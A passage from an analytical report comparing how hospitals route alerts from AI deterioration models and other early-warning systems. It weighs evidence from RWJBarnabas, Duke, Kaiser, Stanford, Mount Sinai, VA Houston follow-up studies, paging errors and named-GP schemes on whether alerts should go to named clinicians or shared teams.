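The advantage of a dedicated team is that its members have the skills to treat a patient who is close to collapse and can leave what they are doing to respond. They are only fully free to leave if they have no other patients. PSQH's *Top Rapid Response Teams Have Increased Autonomy* describes interviews with 158 staff at nine American hospitals. At the hospitals with the best resuscitation results, the team had no competing duties and also helped nurses watch at-risk patients. *Emergency critical care* cites a systematic review that found no link between a team's membership and patients'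 outcomes, but noted that the best results came from experienced, dedicated teams that staff were required to call.

These comparisons don't test one person against many, because both systems can send several people. Boston's rule can bring four to the bedside, and Kansas City's dedicated team has three. The Boston group also avoids the volunteer's dilemma, because the rules give each member set tasks and the doctor can't leave the visit to someone else. The two systems differ in whether they call clinicians already responsible for the patient or a team that is free to respond.

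The programmes in Boston and Denver may not have changed who received the call, since ward nurses had long taken their worries to the patient's own doctors. The new programmes specified when the nurse had to call and required the doctor to come. Boston also held staff accountable for the result. *Systematic Quality Improvement in Medicine* describes a team that evaluated every trigger and checked after each cardiac arrest whether someone should have called earlier. If the programmes saved lives, they did so by spelling out the duty of the doctors whom nurses already called. A hospital could do the same for an AI alert before deciding whether to send it elsewhere.

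A fair comparison would use the same calling criteria, the same duty to attend and the same review of missed calls for both kinds of team. MERIT's comparison hospitals instead left the primary team's response as it was. The trial found that adding a dedicated team had no clear benefit over usual care, but it didn't test such a team against Boston's rule.

### Using both teams in turn

Some hospitals use a two-tier system, in which the patient's own doctors or a senior nurse respond to early signs of trouble and the rapid response team responds to severe ones. This keeps most calls with people who know the patient and saves the team for cases that need it.

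*Characteristics and outcomes of patients admitted to ICU* (2014) compared patients admitted to intensive care after a rapid response team visit, before and after a hospital adopted a two-tier response system. Among patients whose call was for fast breathing, a fast heart rate or staff concern, the death rate in intensive care fell from 29% to 9%. Death rates after other kinds of call did not change.

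The patients' predicted risk of death on arrival fell as well. They may have been healthier because help reached them sooner, as the researchers suggest, or because the new system sent less seriously ill patients to intensive care. The figures also leave out anyone who died on the ward while the primary team was still handling the problem. Such deaths are the main danger of asking the primary team first, so a better test would follow every patient from the first warning sign, including those the dedicated team never saw.

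## AI alerts in everyday hospital use, by who receives them

In 2023 RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, decided that the rapid response team should get the alert when a predictive model put a ward patient in its highest-risk band. Its planning committee chose the team over the patient's senior doctor or bedside nurse to limit administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's, a trade publication for hospital managers. Duke, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford sent alerts from similar models to other recipients. None of these hospitals randomised the recipient, and all introduced new duties along with the alerts.

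### Straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that comes with Epic's hospital record software. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient from 0 to 100, using 31 items in the record such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When a patient scores 60 or above, the software texts the response team and gives the main reason for the alert. The alert goes to a small group, but everyone in it has the job of responding.

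The group's study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health reports that 18.6% of high-risk patients died in hospital after the system went live, compared with 23.1% before. The share of stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The extra calls can hardly explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a call and four to five fewer died. For the extra calls alone to explain this, the team would have had to save about one life for every three extra patients it saw, but fewer than one in four high-risk patients had been dying before. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway, which the number of calls doesn't measure.

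Some of the fall in deaths reflects a change in the patients. The raw percentages imply a 24% drop in the odds of death, but the drop was 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The researchers credit the remaining drop to the whole programme, not just to the alerts sent to the response team. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, senior author Stephen O'Mahony says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

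The group was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's software, a project due to finish in October 2024, seven months after the alerts went live across the system. Staff at some hospitals may have been learning the new software during the comparison period, so care could have improved later simply because they had got used to it.

In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) takes the steady rate of intensive care transfers as proof that early visits reverse deterioration on the ward. But the rate would also have stayed steady if many of the extra calls were for patients who were never going to need intensive care.

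An older British study had a similar result with a simpler system, which automatically sent abnormal vital signs to a response team. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared 2,139 patients before the change with 2,263 afterwards. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 (8.1% of patients) to 147 (6.5%). Allowing for the larger second group, there was also about one fewer death for every three extra notifications. A benefit that large suggests that something else improved at both sites. The British wards had also acquired a new monitoring system, which may have helped staff notice problems themselves.

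### One nurse on duty

Duke University Hospital sends its AI system's alerts by page to the charge nurse of its Patient Response Team. Duke Raleigh, a sister hospital that adopted the system in January 2026, pages a team of rounding nurses. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation (DIHI) describes the two hospitals' procedures as similar.

The Raleigh nurse reads the chart and briefly visits the patient. If the patient is already deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, bringing in intensive care specialists if necessary. If the patient is stable but worrying, the Raleigh nurse tells the bedside nurse and the doctor who takes first calls. In both cases the Raleigh nurse writes a note and keeps the patient on the list for visits over the next 24 hours. This is a form of two-stage routing, since the patient's doctors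 hear only about cases that concern the Raleigh nurse.

DIHI gives two different figures for the number of pages at Duke University Hospital. It reports a rate of 8.7 a day, but also a total of 3,966 between 28 May 2025 and mid-April 2026, which is an average of 12.3 a day over about 46 weeks. The rate may have fallen because the hospital changed the rules during that period, lengthening the pause between repeat pages and excluding patients on comfort care, who receive treatment only for their symptoms. The lower figure may then be the recent rate. If each page took half an hour of chart reading and bedside assessment, the charge nurses would spend about four hours a day on alerts at the lower rate and six at the higher one. A hospital planning a similar system should probably prepare for the higher figure at first.

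In April 2026, DIHI and its Duke colleagues were still studying whether the alerts prevent deterioration, so Duke has no outcome yet to compare with RWJBarnabas's.

Duke's earlier system used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and showed alerts in the patient's record. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019) compared 42,402 patients before the score was introduced with 42,920 afterwards, at an academic hospital and a community hospital. The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change significantly at either hospital, and ward nurses generally ignored the alerts.

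They had good reason to. The software produced 175,357 alerts, or about 480 a day if they all came in the year after the launch. Only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital were followed by a patient deteriorating within 12 hours. A nurse at the academic hospital who checked every alert would have found one real case in every 45 alerts. A charge nurse couldn't have answered that many alerts either, so this failure doesn't show that ward nurses are the wrong recipients.

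Sending every page to one phone also carries the risk that the phone or the paging software fails. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (2026), a review of 43 studies by Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, found that the studies reported system failures poorly.

### Remote nurses who screen first

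Kaiser Permanente first showed its score to ward clinicians at two pilot hospitals, on a dashboard in the patient record, with updates every six hours. When Kaiser extended the programme, it removed the score from those dashboards and placed remote nurses between the software and the hospitals' response teams. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year for 21 hospitals.

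That is 44 alerts a day in total but only about two per hospital. A dedicated reviewer in each hospital would have almost nothing to do, while a central team gets nearly two alerts an hour. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that a central team may not be feasible for many hospitals, since Kaiser spreads the cost across its whole network. Kaiser also has time to screen alerts because its model is designed to give 12 hours' warning and the alerts don't require an immediate response.

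Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme as 19 hospitals adopted it one after another between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 stays in which a patient triggered an alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered one had the system been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10% to 22%), or about one fewer death for every 26 patients with an alert.

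Besides changing who saw the alert first, hospitals in the programme standardised the staffing of their response teams so that a nurse without regular patients was available day and night. They also adopted common procedures for rescue and palliative care, and patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral. Any of these changes might have helped even without a remote nurse.

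A general improvement in hospital care is less likely to explain the results at Kaiser than elsewhere. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a before-and-after study by Winslow and colleagues in which deaths fell both among patients who triggered alerts and among those who never did. Better training or closer attention to deterioration would have that effect. At Kaiser, the adjusted risk of death for patients without alerts was only 3% lower, which could be due to chance. But their intensive care admissions fell by 6%, so the programme's benefits may not have come entirely from the alerts.

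It is also unclear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes to patients' care instructions. If the remote nurses' calls led to faster or better treatment, the records should show some trace of it, unless the important change was in timing that they don't capture.

### The patient's own nurse and doctors

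Stanford Hospital uses the same Epic model as RWJBarnabas but sends the alert to people already caring for the patient. Its workflow chart shows messages going at the same time to the assigned nurse, the patient's resident or intern (doctors in training), and the trainee doctor covering for absent colleagues. Including the covering doctor reduces the risk that the alert reaches only someone who has gone home.

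The nurse and the doctors each receive a message with an instruction to contact the other, so if one side misses the alert, the other should still get in touch. The nurse first assesses the patient with a second nurse. Then the nurse and doctors discuss, in person or by phone, why the patient may be deteriorating and what to do. They choose from a list that includes new orders, a transfer, a specialist's advice and a talk with the patient about the goals of care. Both sides record the result.

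Stanford's clinicians helped to design the alert and, according to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, generally preferred to hear only about high-risk patients instead of seeing a score for everyone. The designers set the threshold at 65 and left the score out of the message in case staff read too much into small differences. The message gives a one in five chance of a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours. At that threshold, the model detects only about one in five of these events.

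The alert burden was low. In the outcome study by Gallo and colleagues, 771 patients reached the threshold over 22 months, while the system was running in one to four units. That works out to one new high-risk patient per unit every two or three days, far fewer than with Duke's old score.

Gallo and colleagues focused on about 960 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. Patients who peaked at 64 are much like those who peaked at 66, but only the second group triggered an alert. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). Deaths were 0.4 points lower (interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher). The main result was no longer significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. A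 similar analysis of patients whose scores were hidden from staff found no significant jump at 65, so some other difference in care at the threshold is a less likely explanation.

This design rules out trends over time as an explanation much better than a before-and-after comparison does, because patients on both sides of the threshold were in hospital during the same months. The original plan was to alert only physicians in six units, then add nurses one unit at a time, which would have helped to isolate the effect of who received the alerts. Gallo and colleagues evaluated only the version that alerted both physicians and nurses.

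In the emergency department described earlier, nurses decided which sepsis alerts to pass on to physicians. Alerting both at once avoids that step. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to get antibiotics on time. But the nurses presumably passed on the more convincing cases, and those patients might have been treated sooner anyway.

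### From alerts to a daily round

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York tested alerts on 2,740 adults in four units. In some units the software sent alerts to the patient's nurses and physicians or to a response team of intensive care physicians. In the others it generated alerts but did not send them, and staff called the response team based on the usual criteria. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) reports that patients in the alert group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, more likely to receive drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days.

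The concurrent comparison group is an advantage over RWJBarnabas's study. But the hospital didn't randomise the units, and with only four of them, a few experienced nurses or an unusually attentive doctor could noticeably affect the results. The Covid-19 pandemic also ended the study early. Because some alerts went to the patient's own clinicians and others to the response team, the overall result doesn't show which recipient is better.

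Mount Sinai later switched to a simpler arrangement in its stepdown units, which care for patients who are stable but need close monitoring. Each day, a team of intensive care physicians now visits the 15 patients with the highest scores and advises the doctors and nurses treating them. The workload no longer depends on how many patients cross a threshold. But the patient ranked sixteenth gets no visit, however high the score, and a patient whose score jumps just after the round may wait nearly a day.

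### Comparing the results

| System | First to receive the alert | Alerts per day | Required response | Study design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Response team members | – | Assess the patient | Before and after, 11 hospitals | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |
| Duke, current | Response team's charge nurse | 8.7 to 12.3 | Read chart, visit, tell doctor if concerned | Study under way in April 2026 | None yet |
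| Duke, earlier score | Ward nurses | About 480 in two hospitals | – | Before and after, two hospitals | No significant change in transfers or deaths |
| Kaiser | Remote nurses | About 44 for 21 hospitals | Screen chart, call response nurse, follow up | Staggered introduction, 19 hospitals | Risk of death 16% lower |
| Stanford | Patient's nurse and doctors | One or two for four units | Discuss, use checklist, record plan | Patients just above and below threshold | Fewer escalations, no clear change in deaths |
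| Mount Sinai, study | Patient's clinicians or response team | – | Evaluate the patient | Units with and without alerts | More escalation, fewer deaths |

These hospitals define success differently. At Stanford, a response team call was part of the bad outcome the alert was meant to prevent, while RWJBarnabas presents more calls as a sign that its system works. Mount Sinai's paper, whose title includes "Prevent Escalation of Care", reports more escalation, which the hospital considers a benefit because treatment started earlier. These figures depend partly on who receives the alert. An alert sent to the response team will produce more team visits, while a nurse and doctor who meet at the bedside may solve the problem without calling the team. Fewer calls at Stanford might mean that patients were healthier, or only that the same patients got help from different people.

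Deaths are easier to compare, and they show no advantage for any route. The raw fall in mortality was 4.5 percentage points at RWJBarnabas, where the response team receives alerts directly, and 4.6 points at Kaiser, where remote nurses screen them first. Stanford's interval is wide enough to include a fall of the same size. The close match between RWJBarnabas and Kaiser may be a coincidence, because the hospitals differ and they counted deaths differently (in hospital at RWJBarnabas, within 30 days at Kaiser). But the figures don't suggest that adding or removing a central reviewer makes a large difference to survival. None of these studies randomised patients or units to receive alerts, unlike the CONCERN and Barnes-Jewish trials.

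### How long to silence repeat alerts

Duke's system recalculates every 20 minutes, so without a pause between alerts, a patient who stayed above the threshold could trigger 72 pages a day. The original four-hour pause reduced the maximum to six, and the present six-hour pause reduces it to four. DIHI says the response nurses helped to make the change to a longer pause, which also gives time for new test results to come in.

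Most pages are still repeats. Duke's 3,966 pages covered 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay, so almost two-thirds were about a patient who had already triggered one. Duke Raleigh has a similar ratio, with 190 pages for 73 stays. The nurses leading the Raleigh team are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes about the same patients. If third and fourth pages rarely lead to a new note, a longer pause would save work at little risk.

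Pausing repeat alerts is dangerous because the pause applies even when nobody responded to the first one. Duke's model predicts deterioration within 12 hours, so if the charge nurse misses a page, half of that time passes before the next. At Stanford, a patient can trigger a phone alert only once every 24 hours, although the alert concerns the next 6 to 18 hours. A patient whose nurse and doctors all overlook the message could be in intensive care before the second one. Stanford reduces this risk by alerting several people and keeping a flag in the patient list. Kaiser relies less on repeats because its remote nurses check whether the hospital has acted.

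RWJBarnabas blocks an alert if the patient has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours, or is already receiving intensive care or comfort care. The six-hour rule avoids sending two warnings about what may be the same illness, but it works only if the earlier alert reached someone who could deal with the whole problem. If a sepsis alert went to a ward nurse who ruled out infection, the response team might not hear for six hours that the patient was deteriorating for another reason.

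A safer rule would start the pause when someone acknowledges the alert, rather than when the software sends it. A timeout could handle unanswered pages, and a nurse who had seen the patient would still get six hours without another page about the same case.

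## Clinic and hospital records: missed results, wrong pages and shared queues

A rule that silences an alert once somebody acknowledges it relies on people acting on the alerts they open. Records from a Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Houston, part of the US government's health system for former service members, show how often clinicians open alerts without acting on them. The records also allow a rare comparison of alerts sent to one clinician with alerts sent to two.

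*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) followed outpatient scans and X-rays at the centre and its five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists flagged 1,196 of 123,638 imaging tests as needing action, more than 60% of them because of a possible new cancer. Each flag sent an alert to an inbox that clinicians saw whenever they logged on or switched between patients. They could ignore the inbox, and an unopened alert disappeared after two weeks.

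The clinician who ordered the test always got the alert. If that person was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, the software sent a second alert to the patient's primary care doctor. The researchers checked after two weeks whether anyone had opened the alert, and after four weeks whether anyone had acted on it, for example by contacting the patient or ordering another test. When the chart showed no response, they usually phoned the clinician to ask.

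### Two recipients, fewer responses

Nobody opened 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% had no timely follow-up. Both failures were more common when two clinicians received the alert. Some of the groups in the table overlap.

| Alerts in Houston | Number | Nobody opened it | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to one clinician | 589 | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Sent to two clinicians | 607 | 24.0% | 8.7% |
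| Test ordered by a trainee | 192 | 49.0% | 9.9% |
| No phone call, patient not admitted | 745 | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Radiologist also phoned, patient not admitted | 206 | 17.0% | 1.5% |

After adjustment for differences such as the type of scan and the clinician's specialty, a second recipient doubled the odds that nobody opened the alert (odds ratio 2.02, 95% interval 1.22 to 3.36) and the odds that the patient got no timely follow-up (1.99, 1.06 to 3.48). The raw difference in follow-up was much smaller and could be due to chance. Adjustment probably widened it because emergency doctors' orders would normally trigger a second alert, and only 3.0% of their tests went without follow-up, compared with 9.5% in primary care.

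A second recipient should have made an alert more likely to count as opened, because only one of the two clinicians had to open it. If each clinician independently missed 12% of alerts, both would miss only 1.4%. For both to miss 24%, each would have to miss about half. In the e-mail experiment by Blair and colleagues, adding a second recipient lowered each person's reply rate only from 38% to 33%, so diffusion of responsibility is unlikely to explain the whole difference in Houston.

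An obvious alternative explanation is who ordered the tests. Trainees worked in the clinics for only half a day to a day every two weeks, so an alert could easily expire before they returned. *How context affects electronic health record–based test result follow-up* (Menon, Smith and Sittig, 2014) reports similar problems across the VA system. Tests ordered by trainees often caused problems because the trainees moved on to other sites, and responsibilities were often unclear when a clinician's alerts went to a stand-in. The circumstances that triggered a second alert in Houston were therefore risky even without the second alert.

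The rule required a second recipient for all 192 alerts about trainees' tests, and nobody opened 94 of them. If the rule was always followed, 52 of the other 415 alerts sent to two clinicians went unopened, or 12.5%, almost the same as the rate for a single recipient. The raw difference would then come almost entirely from trainees' tests. The adjusted odds ratio of 2.02 already accounts for trainees, so it must depend on other differences between clinicians that these raw figures don't show.

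But a trainee's absence doesn't explain why the primary care doctor, usually a permanent member of staff, left the same alert unopened. Some of these doctors may have assumed the trainee would deal with it, and others knew about the result anyway. For 74 of the 94 unopened alerts, the patient's chart still showed a response, and in 40 of those cases someone other than the trainee had responded.

There is also some direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility. When the researchers phoned clinicians about missing follow-up, seven volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The researchers weren't collecting explanations, so the true number was probably higher. Singh and colleagues recommend that every institution publish a rule on whether the primary care doctor or the person who ordered the test must act. Stanford's two-person alert reduces the same risk by prompting the nurse and doctors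 to contact each other.

### Opened alerts without follow-up

In Houston, 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones had no timely follow-up, a difference that could be due to chance. Somebody had opened 71 of the 92 alerts without timely follow-up. Most patients whose alerts went unopened still got care, because clinicians could read the radiologist's report in the chart or hear about it from a colleague.

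A companion study of laboratory results found much the same. Singh and Thomas (2010), in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*, examined 1,163 alerts about four kinds of abnormal result, including very high blood sugar and signs of hepatitis C. Nobody opened 10.2% of the alerts, and 6.8% had no timely follow-up. Opened alerts lacked timely follow-up 6.4% of the time and unopened ones 10.1% of the time, but the difference was again not significant.

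Each study may have been too small to show a difference. Together, they had 138 lapses among 2,023 opened alerts (6.8%) and 33 among 336 unopened ones (9.8%), a difference of borderline statistical significance. Opening an alert probably helps a little, but a hospital that counted only unopened alerts would have missed four-fifths of the lapses in these studies.

Follow-up of laboratory results was much more likely to fail when the result pointed to a new diagnosis than when the patient's condition was already known (odds ratio 7.35). A patient with known diabetes probably has a doctor who is already treating it, while a new diagnosis needs someone to take it on. Having a doctor responsible for the illness may therefore matter as much as having someone responsible for the alert. The difference could also arise because evidence of follow-up is easier to find in the chart of a patient who is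 already having treatment.

The lapses could harm patients. Within nine months, 26 of the 92 patients in the imaging study had a new diagnosis, and 11 of these were cancers. The researchers' calls seem to have helped, since clinicians had taken the appropriate action in half of the 92 cases a week later, but the study had no comparison group without calls.

### Why a phone call did so well

When radiologists phoned a clinician or spoke to one in person as well as sending the alert, the odds of missed follow-up were 88% lower than with an electronic alert alone (odds ratio 0.12, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.38). A call reaches one identified person, who has to respond before hanging up, so it combines named routing with immediate acknowledgement. If nobody answers, the radiologist can try someone else.

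Most of this advantage may come from which cases radiologists chose to phone about. Hospital rules required a call only for life-threatening or emergency findings, and a clinician who learns of one would probably act quickly however the news arrived. The analysis adjusted for the type of scan but not for the urgency of the finding. Half of the alerts without follow-up were about chest X-rays, which often raised suspicion of a slow-growing problem that nobody would normally phone about. It is unclear whether calls about such problems would have worked as well.

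Calls made almost no difference to whether anyone opened the electronic alert. Clinicians who had already heard the result had little reason to open it, so the hospital's software would have recorded some of the best responses as failures. An AI system that repeats an alert until somebody clicks on it could keep interrupting people who are already treating the patient.

### The wrong name in the software

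At the same Houston centre, the software sent some alerts to somebody who couldn't act on them. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, investigated positive stool tests, which can be an early sign of bowel cancer. Many patients took a test card home and never returned it, so the laboratory entered the order only when a card came back. If the card didn't name the clinician who had asked for the test, staff entered a member of the laboratory instead, and the alert went to that person.

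This workaround was supposed to be safe because the software would also alert the patient's primary care doctor, but a wrong setting stopped that second alert. The laboratory employee got the result, the doctor did not, and neither knew anything was wrong. Of 117 alerts sent to the laboratory this way, 29.9% had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the other stool-test alerts. After the hospital corrected the setting in November 2008, the share of laboratory alerts without timely follow-up fell to 5.4%.

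The fix added a second recipient and improved follow-up. This need not contradict the imaging study, in which both recipients could have acted. Here, the laboratory employee could not arrange a colonoscopy, the usual next test, so the doctor had little reason to leave the result to that person. A backup recipient may be safest when only one of the two could reasonably expect to handle the case.

This comparison is stronger than most before-and-after studies because the other stool-test alerts serve as a control. The share of those alerts without follow-up barely changed (4.5% before and 6.6% after), so a general improvement in the clinics is unlikely to explain the result. The investigators couldn't determine when the wrong setting first appeared. They found it only because they traced unanswered results back through the system, which suggests that similar errors elsewhere could last for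 years.

### Pages to doctors who had gone home

The software in Houston had a wrong setting, but a correct address can also go out of date. According to AHRQ PSNet, a study of two teaching hospitals found that 1,409 of 10,190 pages sent over two months (14%) went to the wrong clinician. Brian Wong, a doctor at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto, led the study. *Less is More*, the hospital's account of the study (Kim, 2009), explains that Wong counted a page as an error if the doctor who received it was off duty.

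About 15% of the misdirected pages needed immediate action. Another 32% needed urgent attention for problems such as a sharp drop in blood pressure or a very abnormal test result, according to HCPLive's *One in Seven Pages is Sent to the Wrong Physician*. Together these amount to about 660 pages in two months, or 11 a day across the two hospitals.

The 14% error rate is well above the 5.6% absence rate at which a named person and a pool of five did equally well in the volunteer's dilemma example. But a misdirected page may still be answered. HCPLive points out that the study didn't measure whether the off-duty doctor replied, and nurses who get no answer can try someone else. The study therefore shows how often pages went to the wrong doctor, but not how much longer patients waited as a result.

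Software that pages the wrong person will not try someone else unless its designers add a timeout. A nurse may know that a particular doctor left at five o'clock, but an automatic alert goes to whoever is on the list. If a hospital connects a predictive model to an unreliable staff list, its alerts could therefore reach the right person less reliably than alerts from nurses do.

Sunnybrook's lists were unreliable partly because staff kept pager numbers in several places around each ward. Wong removed those lists and had nurses send pages through a program linked to the doctors' schedules. Each of the four medical teams also chose one resident per shift to take all its pages, an on-duty role like Duke's charge nurse. The hospital was still studying the effects when Kim wrote.

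The problem was not confined to Toronto or the 2000s. Carson, Gottheil and colleagues (2019), in *Paging the Right Resident the First Time on General Internal Medicine*, describe a Canadian hospital where staff reported that pages often went to the wrong residents. *Using Quality Improvement Methods to Enhance Nurse-Physician Communication* reports that residents at a VA hospital in Tennessee frequently got pages about patients they weren't managing. The system there took each patient's "first contact" from the admission order, which is a poor source for the current contact because the patient or the doctor may have changed teams by the time anything goes wrong.

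### From a shared queue to a doctor's own patients

In August 2008, an emergency department in northern California stopped keeping waiting patients in a shared queue and began assigning each one to a doctor on arrival. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2015) compared records from before and after the change. The average wait fell by 9%, or four minutes for a typical patient of medium severity, although queueing theory predicts longer waits with separate queues. Total time in the department fell by 17%, or 39 minutes.

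These figures are relative to the department's area for minor illnesses, which kept the old system, so the comparison removes any improvement that sped up both areas equally. But the two areas treated different kinds of patients, and an improvement that helped only the sicker ones would still distort the result.

An earlier version of the paper, Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), describes the two systems. Before the change, patients went back to the waiting room after a nurse assessed them. When a bed became free, the nurse moved the most urgent patient into it and gave that patient to the next doctor in a fixed rotation. After the change, the nurse used the same rotation but assigned the doctor at the first assessment. Each doctor could then see on screen which patients in the waiting room were theirs.

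Doctors had to follow the rotation under both systems, so the shared queue was less flexible than a textbook queue, where any free worker can take the next case. It may have performed worse than a true pool would have. The new system had an inefficiency too. One doctor recalled that "sometimes there were patients in the waiting room when there was an open bed", because the bed belonged to a different doctor.

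Song and colleagues attribute the faster care to ownership of patients. A doctor who chased a late test result or discharged a patient promptly now freed a bed for the next person on their own list, whereas under the old system the bed could have gone to any doctor's patient. The change also removed a reason to slow down near the end of a shift. Doctors took no new patients in their last two hours, so under the old system a doctor who slowed down just before then could leave people in the waiting room for the next doctor.

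The working paper tested whether less slacking near the end of a shift could explain the 39 minutes by comparing the last two hours with the two hours before them. After the change, patients discharged per hour rose by 0.05 more in the earlier two hours. That is only one extra patient every ten shifts, so less slacking can explain very little of the 39 minutes.

The doctors don't seem to have saved time by doing less. The working paper found no significant change in the use of X-rays or in the share of patients admitted to the hospital, relative to the minor-illness area. Deaths in the department did not rise. The working paper estimated that the time saved was 10%, compared with 17% in the published version, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

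Much else changed besides the name on the chart. Each doctor gained control of six beds and two hallway trolleys, and worked mainly with two nurses. These changes alone might have saved time, since doctors no longer had to walk around the whole department or work with a different nurse for each patient. The study can't separate their effect from that of assigning patients earlier.

Only about four of the 39 minutes came from a shorter wait to see a doctor, and the rest came from faster care afterwards. If alerts work the same way, making one person responsible might do more to see a case through than to speed up the first response.

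### A named doctor for everyone over 75

England assigned responsibility to named doctors but made almost none of these practical changes. From April 2014, general practices had to offer every patient aged 75 or over a named general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) accountable for coordinating their care. The practice told the patient the GP's name, usually by letter. But *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*, the plan for a study of the policy, notes that patients could still see any other GP in the practice.

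*Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* (Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) tested the rule with records of 255,469 patients at 200 practices. It used a regression discontinuity design, as Gallo and colleagues did for patients on either side of Stanford's alert threshold. Here the threshold was age 75, where the share of patients with a named GP jumped from 3.5% to 79.8%.

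The main measure was continuity of care, meaning how consistently a patient sees the same doctor. In an example from the Health Foundation, a British charity whose analysts carried out the study, a patient who has five contacts with GPs, three of them with the same one, scores 3/5, or 0.6. Not everyone over 75 had a named GP, so the researchers estimated the effect on patients who had one because of the rule. Put simply, they divided any jump in the score by the 76-percentage-point jump in the share of patients with a named GP.

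The estimated effect over nine months was 0.00 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.02). Even at the top of that range, a patient would see their usual doctor in only two more of every hundred contacts. Neither the number of contacts with GPs nor the number of referrals to specialists changed significantly.

*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it, which gave patients more than nine months to start asking for their named doctor. It found no improvement. On a different scale, from 0 to 1, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients over 75 and from 0.422 to 0.397 among younger ones. Emergency hospital admissions rose more in the older group, but this is weak evidence that the rule did harm, since the risk of an emergency may rise faster with age among older people.

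The English scheme probably failed because the name didn't affect what happened when a patient phoned for an appointment. A receptionist could still offer whichever doctor was free. In California, the assignment determined which doctor would treat the patient, and in which bed. An AI alert that displays a responsible doctor's name but goes to a shared inbox would be more like the English scheme.

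The English result is weaker evidence about alerts that go to the named person. The studies measured which doctor patients saw, so they might have missed an improvement in how reliably abnormal test results reached the right GP. Many patients may also have had a regular doctor before the rule, in which case the letter only confirmed an existing arrangement.

### How to isolate the effect of ownership

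The Houston and California records can't isolate the effect of ownership, because in Houston the patients with two responsible clinicians differed from the other patients from the start, and in California ownership came with beds and nurses. A trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (Dalal 2012) avoided the first problem by randomising doctors. In one group, the hospital doctor and the primary care doctor both received e-mails with test results that arrived after a patient's discharge. The other group received usual care, so the trial couldn't show whether two recipients were better than one.

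A hospital could learn more from its own records by comparing how the same primary care doctor responded to alerts they received alone and alerts they shared. This would control for differences between doctors, but not between patients. The hospital could then require the person who ordered the test to act, without changing who receives the alert. If follow-up improved for shared alerts but not for alerts sent to one person, unclear responsibility would be the most likely explanation.

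Such a study would need about 2,500 alerts in each group, even if every alert is independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting Houston's raw difference in follow-up (8.7% compared with 6.6%). This estimate uses the formula from the discussion of trials. Houston produced about 150 alerts a month, so it would need almost three years to collect enough. Twelve centres of the same size could do so in about three months.

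## Surveys and interviews on alert load and delayed calls

Hospital records show that an alert went unanswered but seldom show why, so researchers have to ask the staff. The reason affects whether alerts should go to a named person or a shared queue. A shared queue might relieve an overloaded doctor, but it would not help a nurse who is afraid to call a doctor.

### How many alerts reach one clinician

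Hardeep Singh, who also led the Houston studies of missed results, and colleagues surveyed 2,590 primary care clinicians in the VA system from June to November 2010. Nextgov's *VA Doctors Suffer From Electronic Information Overload* (2013) puts this at 18% of the system's doctors. The clinicians reported an average of 63 alerts a day. Rice's *87% of Physicians Say Quantity of EHR Alerts 'Excessive'* (2013) reports that 86.9% found the number excessive and 69.6% said it was more than they could manage. ECRI's *“Information Overload” Cited for Missed Test Results in EHRs* (2013) reports that 56% thought the software made it possible to miss results, and 30% said they had missed results themselves and that this had contributed to delays in care.

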